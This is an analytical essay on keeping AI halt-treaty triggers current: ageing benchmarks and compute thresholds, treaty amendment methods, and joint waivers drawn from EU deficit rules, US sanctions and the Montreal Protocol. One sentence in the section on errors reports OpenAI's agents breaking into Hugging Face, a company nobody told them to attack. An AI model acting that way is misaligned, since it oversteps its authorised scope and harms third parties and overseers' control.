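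OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, in 2024 by having three engineers check each of 1,699 older problems. It stopped reporting scores on the set eighteen months later, in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that engineers re-examined 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had not solved consistently and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. Those roughly 82 problems make up 16 percent of the whole set, so a model that always wrote correct code might have scored no higher than about 84 percent. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent.

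Another fault, memorization, raised the scores. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the original solutions or problem texts from memory, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Since some errors lowered the scores and others raised them, all by unknown amounts, nobody could have repaired the test by moving the threshold. Epoch AI still runs 484 of the problems but now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

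METR ran out of hard tasks for measuring a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) explained in March that its test had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. On 8 May it added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and on 20 November it released a version of the test with much longer tasks. A treaty with a threshold of 24 hours would have had no valid test for the 28 weeks in between. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), time horizons had been doubling every four months, and at that pace they would have tripled during the gap.

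Harder tests exist, but scores on them are not comparable with scores on the old ones. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, give models 68 problems that no mathematician had solved by August 2026, with a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra scored 3 percent. If a treaty had switched from Tier 4 to this test and kept a threshold of 50 percent, Astra would have been halted under Tier 4 but cleared under the new test.

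### The ageing of compute lines

A compute threshold becomes outdated as training becomes more efficient. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years a model trained just under an unchanged threshold can have capabilities that would have required rᵗ times as much computation when the drafters set the threshold. After two years, that factor is 9 if r is 3 and 36 if r is 6.

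Nobody knows r with much confidence. The MIRI Technical Governance Team cites about threefold a year but adds that recent data suggest a much faster trend. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), from the same institute, cites estimates from 3 to 60. Part of the difficulty is deciding when two models have the same capability, since a new method may help a lot with programming but hardly at all with biology.

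| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Gain in efficiency after two years | Time until a run of 10²⁴ operations matches one that needed 10²⁶ at signing |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9 times | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 36 times | 2.6 years |
| 60-fold | 3,600 times | 1.1 years |

The limit would start to go out of date before the treaty took effect. The MIRI team imagines that its agreement would begin one or two years after it wrote the draft. By then, even at the slowest of these rates, training within a limit of 10²⁴ operations would be 3 to 9 times more efficient. The draft would then slow further gains by restricting research on better algorithms and allowing monitored training runs to use only algorithms that existed before the agreement. Barnett warns that such restrictions would work much less well once AI systems can do the research themselves.

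That may already be starting. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic's research. METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and it attributed most of it to AI. Nobody can convert benchmark points directly into r, but the result is a reason to expect that a threshold based on past trends will become outdated sooner than its drafters planned.

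A treaty body can lower the compute limit, but it then has to lower other limits too. A 16-chip cluster, which Scher and colleagues' draft leaves unmonitored, would need two years to reach the draft's compute limit. If that limit falls ninefold to keep pace with efficiency, the cluster reaches it in 81 days, and restoring the two-year margin would require monitoring any cluster with more than one chip. If the limit falls 36-fold, the cluster reaches it in 20 days, and even a single chip could reach it in less than two years. Barnett expects that restricting compute will become infeasible if efficiency keeps improving, for example once one consumer chip is enough to train a dangerous model.

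Developers can also get around a training compute threshold. They can let a finished model work on a problem for longer, which makes it more capable without adding to its training compute, or spread one training run over many clusters, each too small to attract inspection. Lowering the threshold would do little about longer working times, because inspectors would have to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them.

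### Errors in both directions

An old rule can miss new dangers. None of the six tripwires that Karnofsky listed in 2024 describes a model that breaks into a company nobody told it to attack, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July 2026. His list does cover cyber skill, so a treaty based on it might by luck have caught the same models on those grounds.

An old rule can also halt harmless work. Once every new model passes a test, a trigger based on it stops them all, including models no more dangerous than products already on sale. A compute threshold can similarly block a large training run meant for a narrow purpose. The MIRI team's agreement therefore allows exemptions, for example for medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Someone would have to decide which models count as medical, and a company that wanted to train a general model would have a reason to give it a medical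 purpose.

Even a current test may trigger a halt too early. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real work because their designers choose tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He cites OpenAI's data on its own use of AI, in which the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If he is right, a threshold of 40 hours on a benchmark would stop models that cannot do a real 40-hour job. But his evidence comes from AI companies, which would want their models to look weak if a halt were near.

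### How treaties and laws update themselves

Negotiators in other fields have tried several ways of keeping technical rules current. They differ mainly in what happens when the members disagree.

| Method | Example | If members disagree about a change |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | The old text stays |
| Strict default | Ban on commercial whaling | The ban stays |
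| Formula | Catch limits for whales, never used | The number changes without a vote |
| Majority adjustment | Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Two-thirds can bind the rest |
| Tacit acceptance | Convention on safety at sea | The change takes effect, but not for states that object |
| Delegated power | EU AI Act | The European Commission decides, subject to a veto |

A review only sets a date for a discussion. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty meet every five years and adopt conclusions by consensus, and the 2015 and 2022 conferences adopted none. Five years is also far too long for AI. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* concerns tasks that models do without writing out their reasoning. The researchers had used data up to April 2026 to forecast a time horizon of 30 minutes on such tasks by the end of the decade. Astra was released that September, and their estimate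 for it is already in line with a British government figure of 30 minutes.

A strict default keeps a rule in force during a deadlock. The International Whaling Commission's limit on commercial whaling has been zero since the 1985/86 season, and changing it takes three-quarters of the voting members. In 1994 the Commission accepted a formula that scientists had worked out for safe catches, but it has never used the formula because its members could not agree on how to inspect whalers. Since the limit stayed at zero in the meantime, opponents of whaling had no reason to compromise. Norway had objected to the ban in time to be exempt from it, and Japan left the Commission in 2019.

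An AI treaty could make each set of test tasks expire after a year and forbid new frontier training runs until the testing body had approved a replacement. The home state would then want the new tasks finished on time, but its rival would gain from delay. If the testing body prepared a reserve set before the current one took effect, that would remove most of the rival's advantage.

A treaty could remove the vote altogether by using a formula, such as lowering its compute line by a factor of three every year. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the line would be (6/3)² = 4 times too loose after two years, compared with 36 times if it had not changed. If the formula assumed sixfold improvement and efficiency improved only threefold, the line would be four times too strict after two years. The treaty could instead measure r by having testers retrain an old reference model every year with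 the best known methods and count the operations. But companies keep their best methods secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that the company wanted to avoid helping other developers. Each government would probably resist showing its rival similar material, so the measured r would lag behind the true one.

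Formulas based on time horizons have a different weakness. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A rule triggered by any tenfold increase would treat the two steps alike.

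The Montreal Protocol is the most encouraging precedent. In 1987 its members agreed to halve their use of certain ozone-destroying chemicals, and adjustments in 1990 and 1992 turned that into a complete phase-out by 1996. If members cannot reach consensus on an adjustment, two-thirds of those voting can adopt it, as long as they include most of the developing countries and most of the others. The adjustment then binds every member, even those that voted against it. Members can adjust the rules only for chemicals the treaty already covers. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

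Members have so far adopted their adjustments by consensus, so nobody knows whether a great power would obey one it had voted against. The possibility of a vote may still have encouraged them to agree. The procedure also needs enough members to form a majority, so it would not work in the two-member council that Scher and colleagues' draft starts with.

Shipping conventions use tacit acceptance, which means that amendments take effect unless enough members object. The 1960 Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea instead required two-thirds of its members to accept each amendment, and none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 took effect. Under the 1974 convention, a technical amendment takes effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the members, or from members that together own at least half of the world's merchant fleet. Tacit acceptance can be quick.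 In December 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments adopted new security rules for ships and ports, which took effect in July 2004. However, a state that objects is not bound, and under a halt treaty the state most likely to object is the one whose company the change would stop. If drafters copied the fleet clause and counted computing power instead of ships, a country with more than half of the world's AI chips could block any change alone.

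Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can amend the threshold of 10²⁵ operations above which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member governments objects within three months, which either can extend by another three. Better algorithms and more efficient hardware are given as reasons for a change, but the stated aim is for the threshold to reflect the state of the art. The Commission could therefore use the article to defend either raising or lowering the threshold. It should rise as companies build bigger models if it is meant to follow the largest ones, but fall as training becomes more efficient if it is meant to mark a fixed level of danger. Companies have much less reason to fight over this threshold than over a halt, because crossing it brings duties such as assessing risks and reporting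 incidents.

In July 2026 the EU amended its AI Act for the first time. The rules for general-purpose models kept their timetable, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*, but many rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, moved from August 2026 to December 2027. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. The legislators set new fixed dates instead of making the rules wait for the standards. A halt treaty should also use fixed dates, because if a trigger applies only once technicians have finished the test, opponents of the halt benefit from any delay in finishing it.

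### Replacing the tasks and keeping the danger

The Montreal Protocol treats changes to existing limits separately from the addition of new subjects. A halt treaty could go further by fixing the description of each danger and the automatic consequence, while letting technicians replace the test tasks. Governments would settle the political question in advance, and technicians would only have to keep the measurement accurate. METR's experience shows how far this division works in practice.

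In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73, removing 15 and updating 53. The time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent, while that of GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, from 138 to 214 minutes. A treaty with a three-hour threshold would have allowed GPT-5 on the old tasks and banned it on the new ones, although the model had not changed. METR considered the new set an improvement but acknowledged that it measured something slightly different, because METR had updated it without rigid selection criteria. METR had no stake in the result, but a government that did would study which additions raised its rival's score.

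Technicians can reduce this problem by linking the new test to the old one. They run both on the same reference models and move the threshold so that each model stays on the same side of it. Suppose the old test has 50 tasks and a threshold of 25. Model A passes 20 of the old tasks and 8 of the new ones, and model B passes 30 of the old and 18 of the new. The old threshold lies halfway between the two models, so the new one should be 13. If the technicians left it at 25, model B would no longer trigger a halt.

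Linking two tests requires models that score near the threshold on both. Astra would have been nearly useless for linking Tier 4 to the Erdős problems, because it solved almost everything on one and almost nothing on the other. The technicians would also have to keep copies of old models. METR re-scored only 14 of its 33 models in January, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. The link is also only as precise as the scores. METR's 95 percent interval for GPT-5 on the new tasks ran from 117 to 480 minutes, so a treaty would need many more tasks, or several reference models with scores close together, before a link could settle a dispute.

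The tasks that go out of date fastest are also the easiest to mark. Newsroom America explains that developers have improved their models at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for each success and works best when a computer can check the answer. METR's November tests therefore include work that calls for judgment. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's employees considered useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Tasks that call for judgment might last longer, but people have to decide what counts as useful, and a home state can put pressure on them. Treaty drafters have to choose between automatic marking with frequent replacement of tasks and human marking with more discretion. Automatic marking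 probably suits a halt rule better, provided that the treaty funds a steady supply of new tasks.

People will have to write those tasks, since METR's experiment suggests that AI cannot yet do it well. The common fund that pays the testers should pay for the tasks too, because a rival government is unlikely to accept a halt test that an AI company paid for and partly had access to, even without evidence that the access helped. OpenAI had that arrangement with FrontierMath. It paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in the old version. There is no sign that this helped, since GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of those problems and 55 percent of the ones OpenAI had not seen.

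The meaning of a fixed description can change over time. Karnofsky's tripwire for state weapons programmes compares them with a team of top experts in 2023, and the date keeps that standard fixed. His tripwire for AI research refers to the work of a leading company's main research teams, which changes as they hand more of it to AI. A team that mostly supervises AI is easier to replace than one that writes its own code, so a model could meet the description in a few years without being more capable than a model that fails it now. Drafters should therefore attach a date to every comparison with human work. For dangers that nobody has described yet, the states would need an amendment, so this arrangement would be slow to cover the dangers they know least about.

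### Limits on the people who update

Technicians who choose test tasks have some of the discretion that the treaty was meant to remove. The most useful limit is to apply a new test only to models whose training begins after the test is published. Nobody can then write a test to catch or spare a model whose scores are already known, although a government may still guess which skills its company's next model will have. However, this leaves current models facing an ageing test. Scher and colleagues propose a power to tighten a threshold for 30 days, which could cover an emergency.

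This limit should not prevent the correction of plain mistakes. In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. It re-marked old answers to one and found that five earlier entries had been right. It corrected the other problem and reran every model that had scored above 10 percent on Tier 4. Under a halt rule, one extra pass could trigger a halt. Reviewers who do not know which models gave which answers should decide whether the marking was wrong, then apply the correction to every model.

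Old and new tests should also run side by side for a while, so that the technicians can link them and rival experts can look for errors. Until a date that the treaty fixes, only the old test should count, while the testers just record the new scores. In the earlier example of a test with 50 tasks, a model that should not have triggered a halt did so by chance 28 percent of the time. If either of two such tests could trigger the halt, this would happen 49 percent of the time. If the halt required both, it would happen only 8 percent of the time, but the chance of missing a model that should trigger a halt would rise from 20 to 36 percent.

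The technicians would have a tight schedule. Tier 4 went from launch to a nearly perfect score in 14 months. If a test lasted that long and had to overlap with the next one for six months, the next one would have to be ready eight months after the first took effect, so the testing body would have to start writing it almost immediately.

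## Renegotiation when a trigger comes near

Even a halt rule with up-to-date tests works only while its members want to apply it. When a model nears the threshold, the governments that signed the rule may all prefer to continue. They can then agree to set the rule aside without hiding a score or leaving the treaty. Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with a weaker one, and two governments can do the same to a treaty if neither objects.

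### Punishments that both sides would rather skip

Economists study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by cheating whatever the other does, although both do better if neither cheats. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, used these payoffs, with player 1's first in each pair:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 cheats |
|---|---|---|
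| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Player 1 cheats | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Two players who meet only once will both cheat. If they meet repeatedly, a threat can keep them honest. The simplest threat is to end cooperation for good after one act of cheating, so that a cheater gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round. But if player 1 cheats anyway, carrying out the threat hurts player 2 as much as player 1, since each gets 0 a round instead of 2. Player 2 would do better to overlook the offence, and if player 1 expects that, the threat does not deter him.

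A punishment is more credible if it benefits the victim. Suppose player 1 cheats and then has to cooperate for one round while player 2 cheats. In that round player 1 gets −1 and player 2 gets 3, which is more than the 2 that forgiveness would bring, so player 2 will insist on the punishment. If the players value the next round at δ times the present one, cheating and then taking the punishment brings 3 − δ over two rounds, while honesty brings 2 + 2δ, so honesty is better if δ is above 1/3. Player 1 will also accept the punishment if δ is above 1/3, because refusing it gains 1 now but loses 3 in the next round.

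Farrell and Maskin call an agreement weakly renegotiation-proof if the players never reach a point where both would gain by switching to another course in the same agreement. Thirty years later, *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019) corrected a mistake in one of Farrell and Maskin's proofs by making the conditions slightly stricter.

The model leaves out side payments, which governments can easily make. Compared with forgiveness, the punishment leaves player 1 three units worse off and player 2 only one unit better off, so player 1 could offer player 2 two units to skip it and both would gain. The model also assumes that the players will keep meeting and care about later rounds. A government that expects a few months' lead in AI to decide everything gives later rounds almost no weight (δ close to zero), so no later punishment would deter it.

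Full cooperation becomes harder to enforce as more countries take part. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, notes that states "often do renegotiate" and that full cooperation may become impossible to enforce once three or more of them share a problem. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that agreements could do little better than no agreement when many countries share a resource. The number of countries that can sustain full cooperation depends on the problem. A study of environmental treaties published by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, includes a model in which rich countries pay poor ones to conserve wildlife. In that model, as many as 23 countries could sustain full cooperation when it would add only 0.2 units of benefit, but no more than 3 could when it would add 182. Large gains usually come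 with a large temptation to leave the work to others. Only a harsh penalty can deter this, and harsh penalties also hurt the countries that impose them.

Only a few states can train frontier models, which is an advantage by this reasoning. But an agreement among them leaves everyone else exposed to the danger without a vote.

### A halt that one state wants and a halt that neither wants

In the earlier example, the leading state lost 6 from a halt and its rival gained 10. On the day of the trigger, the leader would pay up to 6 to avoid the halt, but its rival would not accept less than 10, so the leader cannot profitably buy a waiver. It can only try to get around the rule, and its rival has a strong incentive to watch it and complain.

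The result depends on the rival gaining more from a halt than the leader loses. If the rival gains only 4, a transfer from the leader worth between 4 and 6 in exchange for setting the rule aside leaves both governments better off. The chips or market access used to persuade a state to sign could then be used to set the rule aside. Fear of AI makes such a deal harder. If each state also values averting the danger at s, the leader loses 6 − s and the rival gains 4 + s, so a deal is possible only if s is below 1.

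Now suppose the rival has caught up, and both states have models about to cross the threshold. A halt stops both, so neither gains on the other, but both lose revenue. Suppose each government would lose 1 by halting, even after counting the danger to its own people, and people elsewhere would lose 8 if work continued. Both governments will waive the halt without any payment, and outsiders will bear the risk. Other countries could in principle offer the two governments more than 2 in total to keep the halt, but dozens of them would have to agree on who pays, and each would hope the others did.

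| Situation on the day of the trigger | Effect of a halt on the leader | Effect on the other signatory | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader ahead, rival gains a lot | −6 | +10 | The leader evades and the rival objects |
| Leader ahead, rival gains less | −6 | +4 | The leader buys a waiver |
| Both about to cross | −1 | −1 | Both waive |

A halt rule can therefore fail because one state evades it or because all the signatories agree to waive it. Fixed protocols, independent testers and automatic consequences help against evasion, because at least one signatory wants the rule applied and can point to a breach. They help much less against a joint waiver, because no signatory will complain. Uncertainty about who will lead the race makes a rule easier to sign, but if the race is still close when the trigger comes near, the signatories are also more likely to waive the rule together.

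### The European limit on deficits

The European Union has tried for three decades to enforce numerical thresholds on its members. In the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, governments that planned to share a currency agreed to keep their yearly budget deficits below 3 percent of GDP and their debts below 60 percent. They feared that heavy borrowing by one member would hurt the rest. The Stability and Growth Pact of 1997 added the steps leading to a fine.

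Sacher (2022), in *Avoiding the Inappropriate*, recounts how Germany wanted automatic sanctions under the EU's Stability and Growth Pact, while France and others wanted ministers to decide. France's side won, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, would recommend each step and finance ministers would vote on it in the Council. According to Seng and Biesenbender (2012), in *Reforming the Stability and Growth Pact in Times of Crisis*, sanctions needed four successful votes by a qualified majority, in which large countries count for more. The accused country could not vote, but any minister who did might later want leniency for their own country.

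By 2003 both Germany and France had exceeded the EU's 3 percent deficit limit, and the Commission recommended moving their cases forward. In November their supporters among the finance ministers blocked the recommendations, over the objections of the Netherlands, Austria, Finland and Spain. The ministers then adopted a text that put both cases on hold. An earlier German government had wanted the procedure to be automatic.

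The Commission sued, and in July 2004 the European Court of Justice ruled that ministers could decline to adopt a recommendation but could not replace it with a decision the Commission had not recommended. The ruling protected the Commission's role in the procedure but did not restore any pressure on the two governments. A year later, the members rewrote the pact along the lines France and Germany wanted, with more room to plead exceptional circumstances and longer deadlines for correcting a deficit.

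Greece evaded the limit by misreporting its figures. In 2004 a new Greek government acknowledged that the deficit had exceeded 3 percent in 1999, the year used to judge the country's admission to the euro. In early 2009 Greece forecast a deficit of 3.7 percent for that year. The government elected in October raised the estimate to 12.5 percent, and the final figure was above 15 percent. A Commission report in January 2010 found deliberate misreporting and political pressure on the statisticians. Admission to the euro and cheap loans were probably stronger motives than fear of a fine, since no government had ever paid one. The misreporting was possible because the government being judged against the limit also kept the accounts.

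### Reverse voting on fines

The Greek crisis led the members to tighten the rules in 2011. A new regulation under the Stability and Growth Pact gives the Commission 20 days to recommend a fine of 0.2 percent of GDP once ministers find that a euro country has not taken effective action to correct its excessive deficit. The fine takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it within 10 days.

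Seng and Biesenbender's vote counts show that reverse voting made it much harder to shield a large country from sanctions. With Germany accused, the other 16 euro members had 184 votes among them. Under the old rule, 48 votes were enough to block a sanction, and France and Italy alone had 58. Under reverse voting, blocking one would take 136 votes, which requires at least eight countries. Seng and Biesenbender expected the change to strengthen the Commission substantially, but noted that it did not make sanctions truly automatic.

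The Commission gained the power but did not use it. Sacher studied four episodes in which it could have moved towards a fine.

| Country and year | What the Commission did |
|---|---|
| Belgium, 2013 | Found that Belgium had not done enough, but proposed no fine because the new rules had come too late in the period |
| France, 2015 | Gave France two more years to correct its deficit |
| Portugal and Spain, 2016 | Recommended cancelling both fines |
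| Italy, 2018 | Dropped its case after Italy reduced its planned deficit |

In July 2016, ministers agreed that neither Portugal nor Spain had taken effective action. The standard fine would have been about €360 million for Portugal and €2 billion for Spain. But the regulation lets the Commission recommend a smaller fine, or none, if a country submits a reasoned request or economic circumstances are exceptional. Both countries submitted requests, the Commission recommended a fine of zero, and the ministers let the recommendation stand. Reverse voting protects any Commission recommendation, even a lenient one, so a minister who wanted a fine would have needed a qualified majority to amend it.

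Sacher traced each decision step by step, partly through interviews. He concluded that officials considered sanctions inappropriate in these cases and deliberately did not use their full powers. Since he chose only cases that ended without a sanction, his study explains the Commission's restraint better than it measures the effect of the voting rule. Still, it is strong evidence that a reverse vote achieves little when the body that must start the process does not want to. Commission president Jean-Claude Juncker answered "because it is France" when asked in 2016 why France had received so much leeway.

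The procedure may have had some effect without fines. *The excessive deficit procedure has never led to a fine* (auf dem Brinke, 2016) counts 38 cases opened by July 2016, of which 32 had closed after an average of four years. The average deficit was 5 percent when a case opened, and almost every country was back below 3 percent when it closed. But most cases began during a deep recession, when deficits are unusually high, so many of these deficits would have fallen anyway.

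Governments have been willing to impose some penalties. Ministers fined Spain €19 million in 2015 and Austria €27 million in 2018 under another part of the 2011 reform, because regional authorities in Valencia and Salzburg had falsified their accounts. The sums were small, the finding was a matter of fact, and few other ministers expected to need the same leniency. In March 2012 ministers voted to suspend €495 million of Hungary's EU funds from January 2013. They lifted the suspension in June 2012, after Hungary changed its budget.

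### The rules since 2024

The EU suspended its limits in 2020 because of the pandemic and replaced much of the system in 2024. Each country now follows its own multi-year path for government spending, though the 3 and 60 percent limits remain. Fines at the last stage of the procedure became smaller and more gradual. The Council of the EU's *Presidency's revised Commission proposal on amending Regulation (EC) No1467/97 (second update)* (2023), a working draft of the law, dropped the minimum fine and had fines accumulate until the country took effective action. The final law caps the fine at 0.05 percent of GDP every six months. The draft also made higher defence investment a reason for leniency, as does the final law.

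By November 2026, ten countries were in the procedure. The Commission put eight cases on hold and asked ministers to find that Bulgaria and Hungary had taken no effective action, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forecasts sharp fiscal challenges by 2027, urges action on skills shortages*. Yeni Şafak's *EU warns 11 states on spending rules, seeks escalation for Bulgaria, Hungary* reports that such a finding could lead the EU to suspend some funding. It also reports that 19 members were using a clause that temporarily relaxes the spending rules. Germany and Lithuania also had deficits above 3 percent, but the Commission saw no need to open a case against either for now, according to Ekonomist's *AB'de bütçe disiplini alarmı*.

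Romania shows how long an excessive deficit procedure can last. It has been in the procedure since April 2020 and had a deficit of 7.8 percent in 2025, as Prompt Media's *Bruxellesul pune pe pauză procedura de deficit excesiv pentru România* (2026) reports. The Commission expects 6 percent in 2026 and 5.6 percent in 2028, and the deadline for getting below 3 percent is now 2030. Romania's case is among those on hold, but Prompt Media stresses that the country must still follow the Council's recommendation and that the Commission will look again in spring 2027.

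The history fits the theory of joint waivers fairly well. At the beginning of 2012, 23 of the 27 members were in the procedure, so nearly every minister who judged another country could expect to be judged in turn. Members could also be lenient without breaking the rules, such as by setting a new deadline or citing another relevant factor. But a fine is an awkward penalty for a deficit, because it takes money from a government already short of it. A halt removes the danger directly, so governments might be more willing to carry one out. The European record is better evidence about how governments treat one another than about whether a halt would fail.

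### Two American laws that Congress undid

A legislature can waive its own automatic rules too. A 1994 American law required the president to punish any country that exploded a nuclear device, unless it was one of the five recognized nuclear powers. He had to end most aid and arms sales to the country, oppose international loans to it, and stop American banks from lending to its government. The law gave him no lasting power to waive the penalties. India tested on 11 May 1998, and President Clinton imposed the sanctions two days later. Pakistan tested on 28 May, and he sanctioned it within days.

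The rule worked as written, and nobody could dispute the trigger or delay the sanctions. But the sanctions also blocked the export credits that Pakistan used to buy American wheat. In July Congress exempted farm exports, in time for a large Pakistani wheat purchase. In October it let the president waive most of the other sanctions for a year, and he began to do so in November. Congress made the waiver power permanent in 1999. President Bush lifted the remaining sanctions in September 2001, when the United States needed Pakistan's help against the Taliban, though neither country had given up its weapons.

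The sanctions had therefore stayed intact for about two months. The farmers who bore their cost had members of Congress to speak for them, while the people protected by a nuclear test ban were spread around the world. Barrett argues that punishing a state usually harms the countries that punish it. A halt treaty enforced by cutting off chip sales would put chip companies in the position of the wheat farmers.

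In the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985, Congress set itself falling targets for the federal deficit, ending in a balanced budget in 1991. If the forecast deficit exceeded the target by more than $10 billion, automatic cuts would follow, half in defence and half in domestic programmes, with pensions and some other spending exempt. The Act's sponsors hoped that both parties would dislike the cuts enough to agree on a budget first.

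| Budget year | Target set in 1985 ($ billion) | Target set in 1987 ($ billion) | Actual deficit ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 172 | | 221 |
| 1987 | 144 | | 150 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269 |

In 1986 the Supreme Court struck down the part of the law that let the head of Congress's audit office determine the cuts, because Congress could remove him from office, so he could not exercise executive power. Congress repaired the law in 1987 by giving the task to the White House budget office. It also raised the deficit targets and postponed the deadline for a balanced budget to 1993, because meeting the old target for 1988 would have required very large cuts.

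Another weakness of the rewritten law was that it compared the target with a forecast, so an optimistic forecast at the right time avoided the cuts, and nobody had to make up the difference if the deficit turned out larger. Congress also moved a military payday from one budget year to another. By 1990 the deficit was too far above the target to hide, and the law called for more than $80 billion in cuts. Congress and President George H. W. Bush replaced the targets with limits on spending. The targets may have restrained some spending, but each time the prescribed cuts became severe, the lawmakers who would have had to accept them changed the rule.

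### Why the ozone treaty's threat held

The members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to restrict trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that stayed outside it, and they did not waive this threat. Barrett credits the threat with bringing in nearly every country. When Russia announced that it would miss its deadline, the other members made it clear, mostly by implication, that they might restrict its trade as well. They also helped to pay for closing its factories, and Russia eventually stopped production.

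The threat of trade restrictions was credible because carrying it out would have served the countries that made it. Without restrictions, production would have moved to non-members, and members' companies would have lost business with little benefit to the ozone layer. The negotiators also paid poor countries to switch to other chemicals, which made the threat easier to defend as fair. Barrett points out that a threat that works never has to be carried out, and members never needed the restrictions they had planned on goods made with the chemicals.

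Companies stopped by a halt would have a similar interest. Their customers would move to any developer that kept training, so the companies would press their governments to enforce the halt against everyone else. A halt that covers all leading developers therefore gains these companies' support when one state is tempted to break it alone. They would stop supporting it if they all preferred to resume.

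Members of the Montreal Protocol renegotiated its rules several times, but to make them stricter. Cheaper substitutes became available, the scientific findings grew more alarming, and governments came to want stricter rules than they had agreed to. The protocol was designed to deal with countries that wanted to break away, but only the members' own interest kept them from jointly waiving the rules. For AI, that interest would have to come from fear of the danger, or from safeguards that made a halt easier to bear.

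### An exit with a price

Treaty drafters can try to keep a state in an agreement by letting it suspend an obligation in return for a concession. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner 2001) studies the escape clauses in almost all trade agreements, which let a government under sudden pressure at home protect an industry for a while if it makes a concession, such as lowering another tariff. In the paper's model, two countries first bargain over the size of the concession, then set their trade policies round after round without knowing how strong the pressure at home will be in later rounds. Governments use the clause all the time if the concession is too small, but a government in serious trouble abandons the agreement if it is too large.

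Suppose the leading state usually loses 6 units of value by halting, but loses 15 if a country outside the treaty is about to overtake it. It would lose 12 by leaving the treaty, through damaged trust and retaliation.

| Price of the escape | When a halt costs 6 | When a halt costs 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Pays and continues | Pays and continues |
| 9 | Halts | Pays and continues, but stays in the treaty |
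| 14 | Halts | Leaves the treaty |

At any price between 6 and 12, the state stays in the treaty and halts in ordinary cases. Rosendorff and Milner add that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach, because governments are less afraid of surprises. They expect these clauses to appear where uncertainty about domestic pressure is high, as it surely is for AI.

Money can make up for a market lost in a trade dispute, but not for an epidemic that a dangerous model helped cause. An option to pay for an exemption therefore suits a limit on training compute, where an extra training run adds some risk, better than a red line for models that can already help someone make a weapon.

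The payment for waiving a halt also has to go to someone other than the two states. If both want to waive the halt and each owes the other 9, the payments cancel out. If each must instead pay 9 into a fund for countries without frontier AI, neither would waive the halt to save 1. The two governments could still agree to abolish the payment, so they would have to deposit the money when they sign, with a trustee who may release it only to the fund's beneficiaries. For companies as valuable as the leading AI developers, the deposits would be many billions of dollars, and governments might refuse to sign.

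### Notice periods and bans on late amendments

A notice period slows down a state that wants to withdraw on its own and gives the others time to respond. The four months Finke proposes is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a set of 86 international agreements Finke cites. A longer period would bind a leading state for longer, but would also leave it exposed if an outsider caught up.

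A notice requirement does not stop the parties from jointly ending the agreement on the day a model crosses the threshold. As Finke points out, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets states end a treaty "at any time by consent of all the parties", provided that they consult the other states that have agreed to be bound by it.

Drafters could also forbid amendments once a model reaches an early-warning score. If the halt begins at 100 passes in a test, for example, the threshold could become fixed as soon as any member's model reaches 80. States that wanted a weaker rule would then have to argue for it before they knew whose model would benefit. But a government whose company had a model at 75 would hurry to change the rule, and one whose company had reached 80 would dispute the warning. The members could also repeal the ban on amendments, as Congress repealed its deficit targets.

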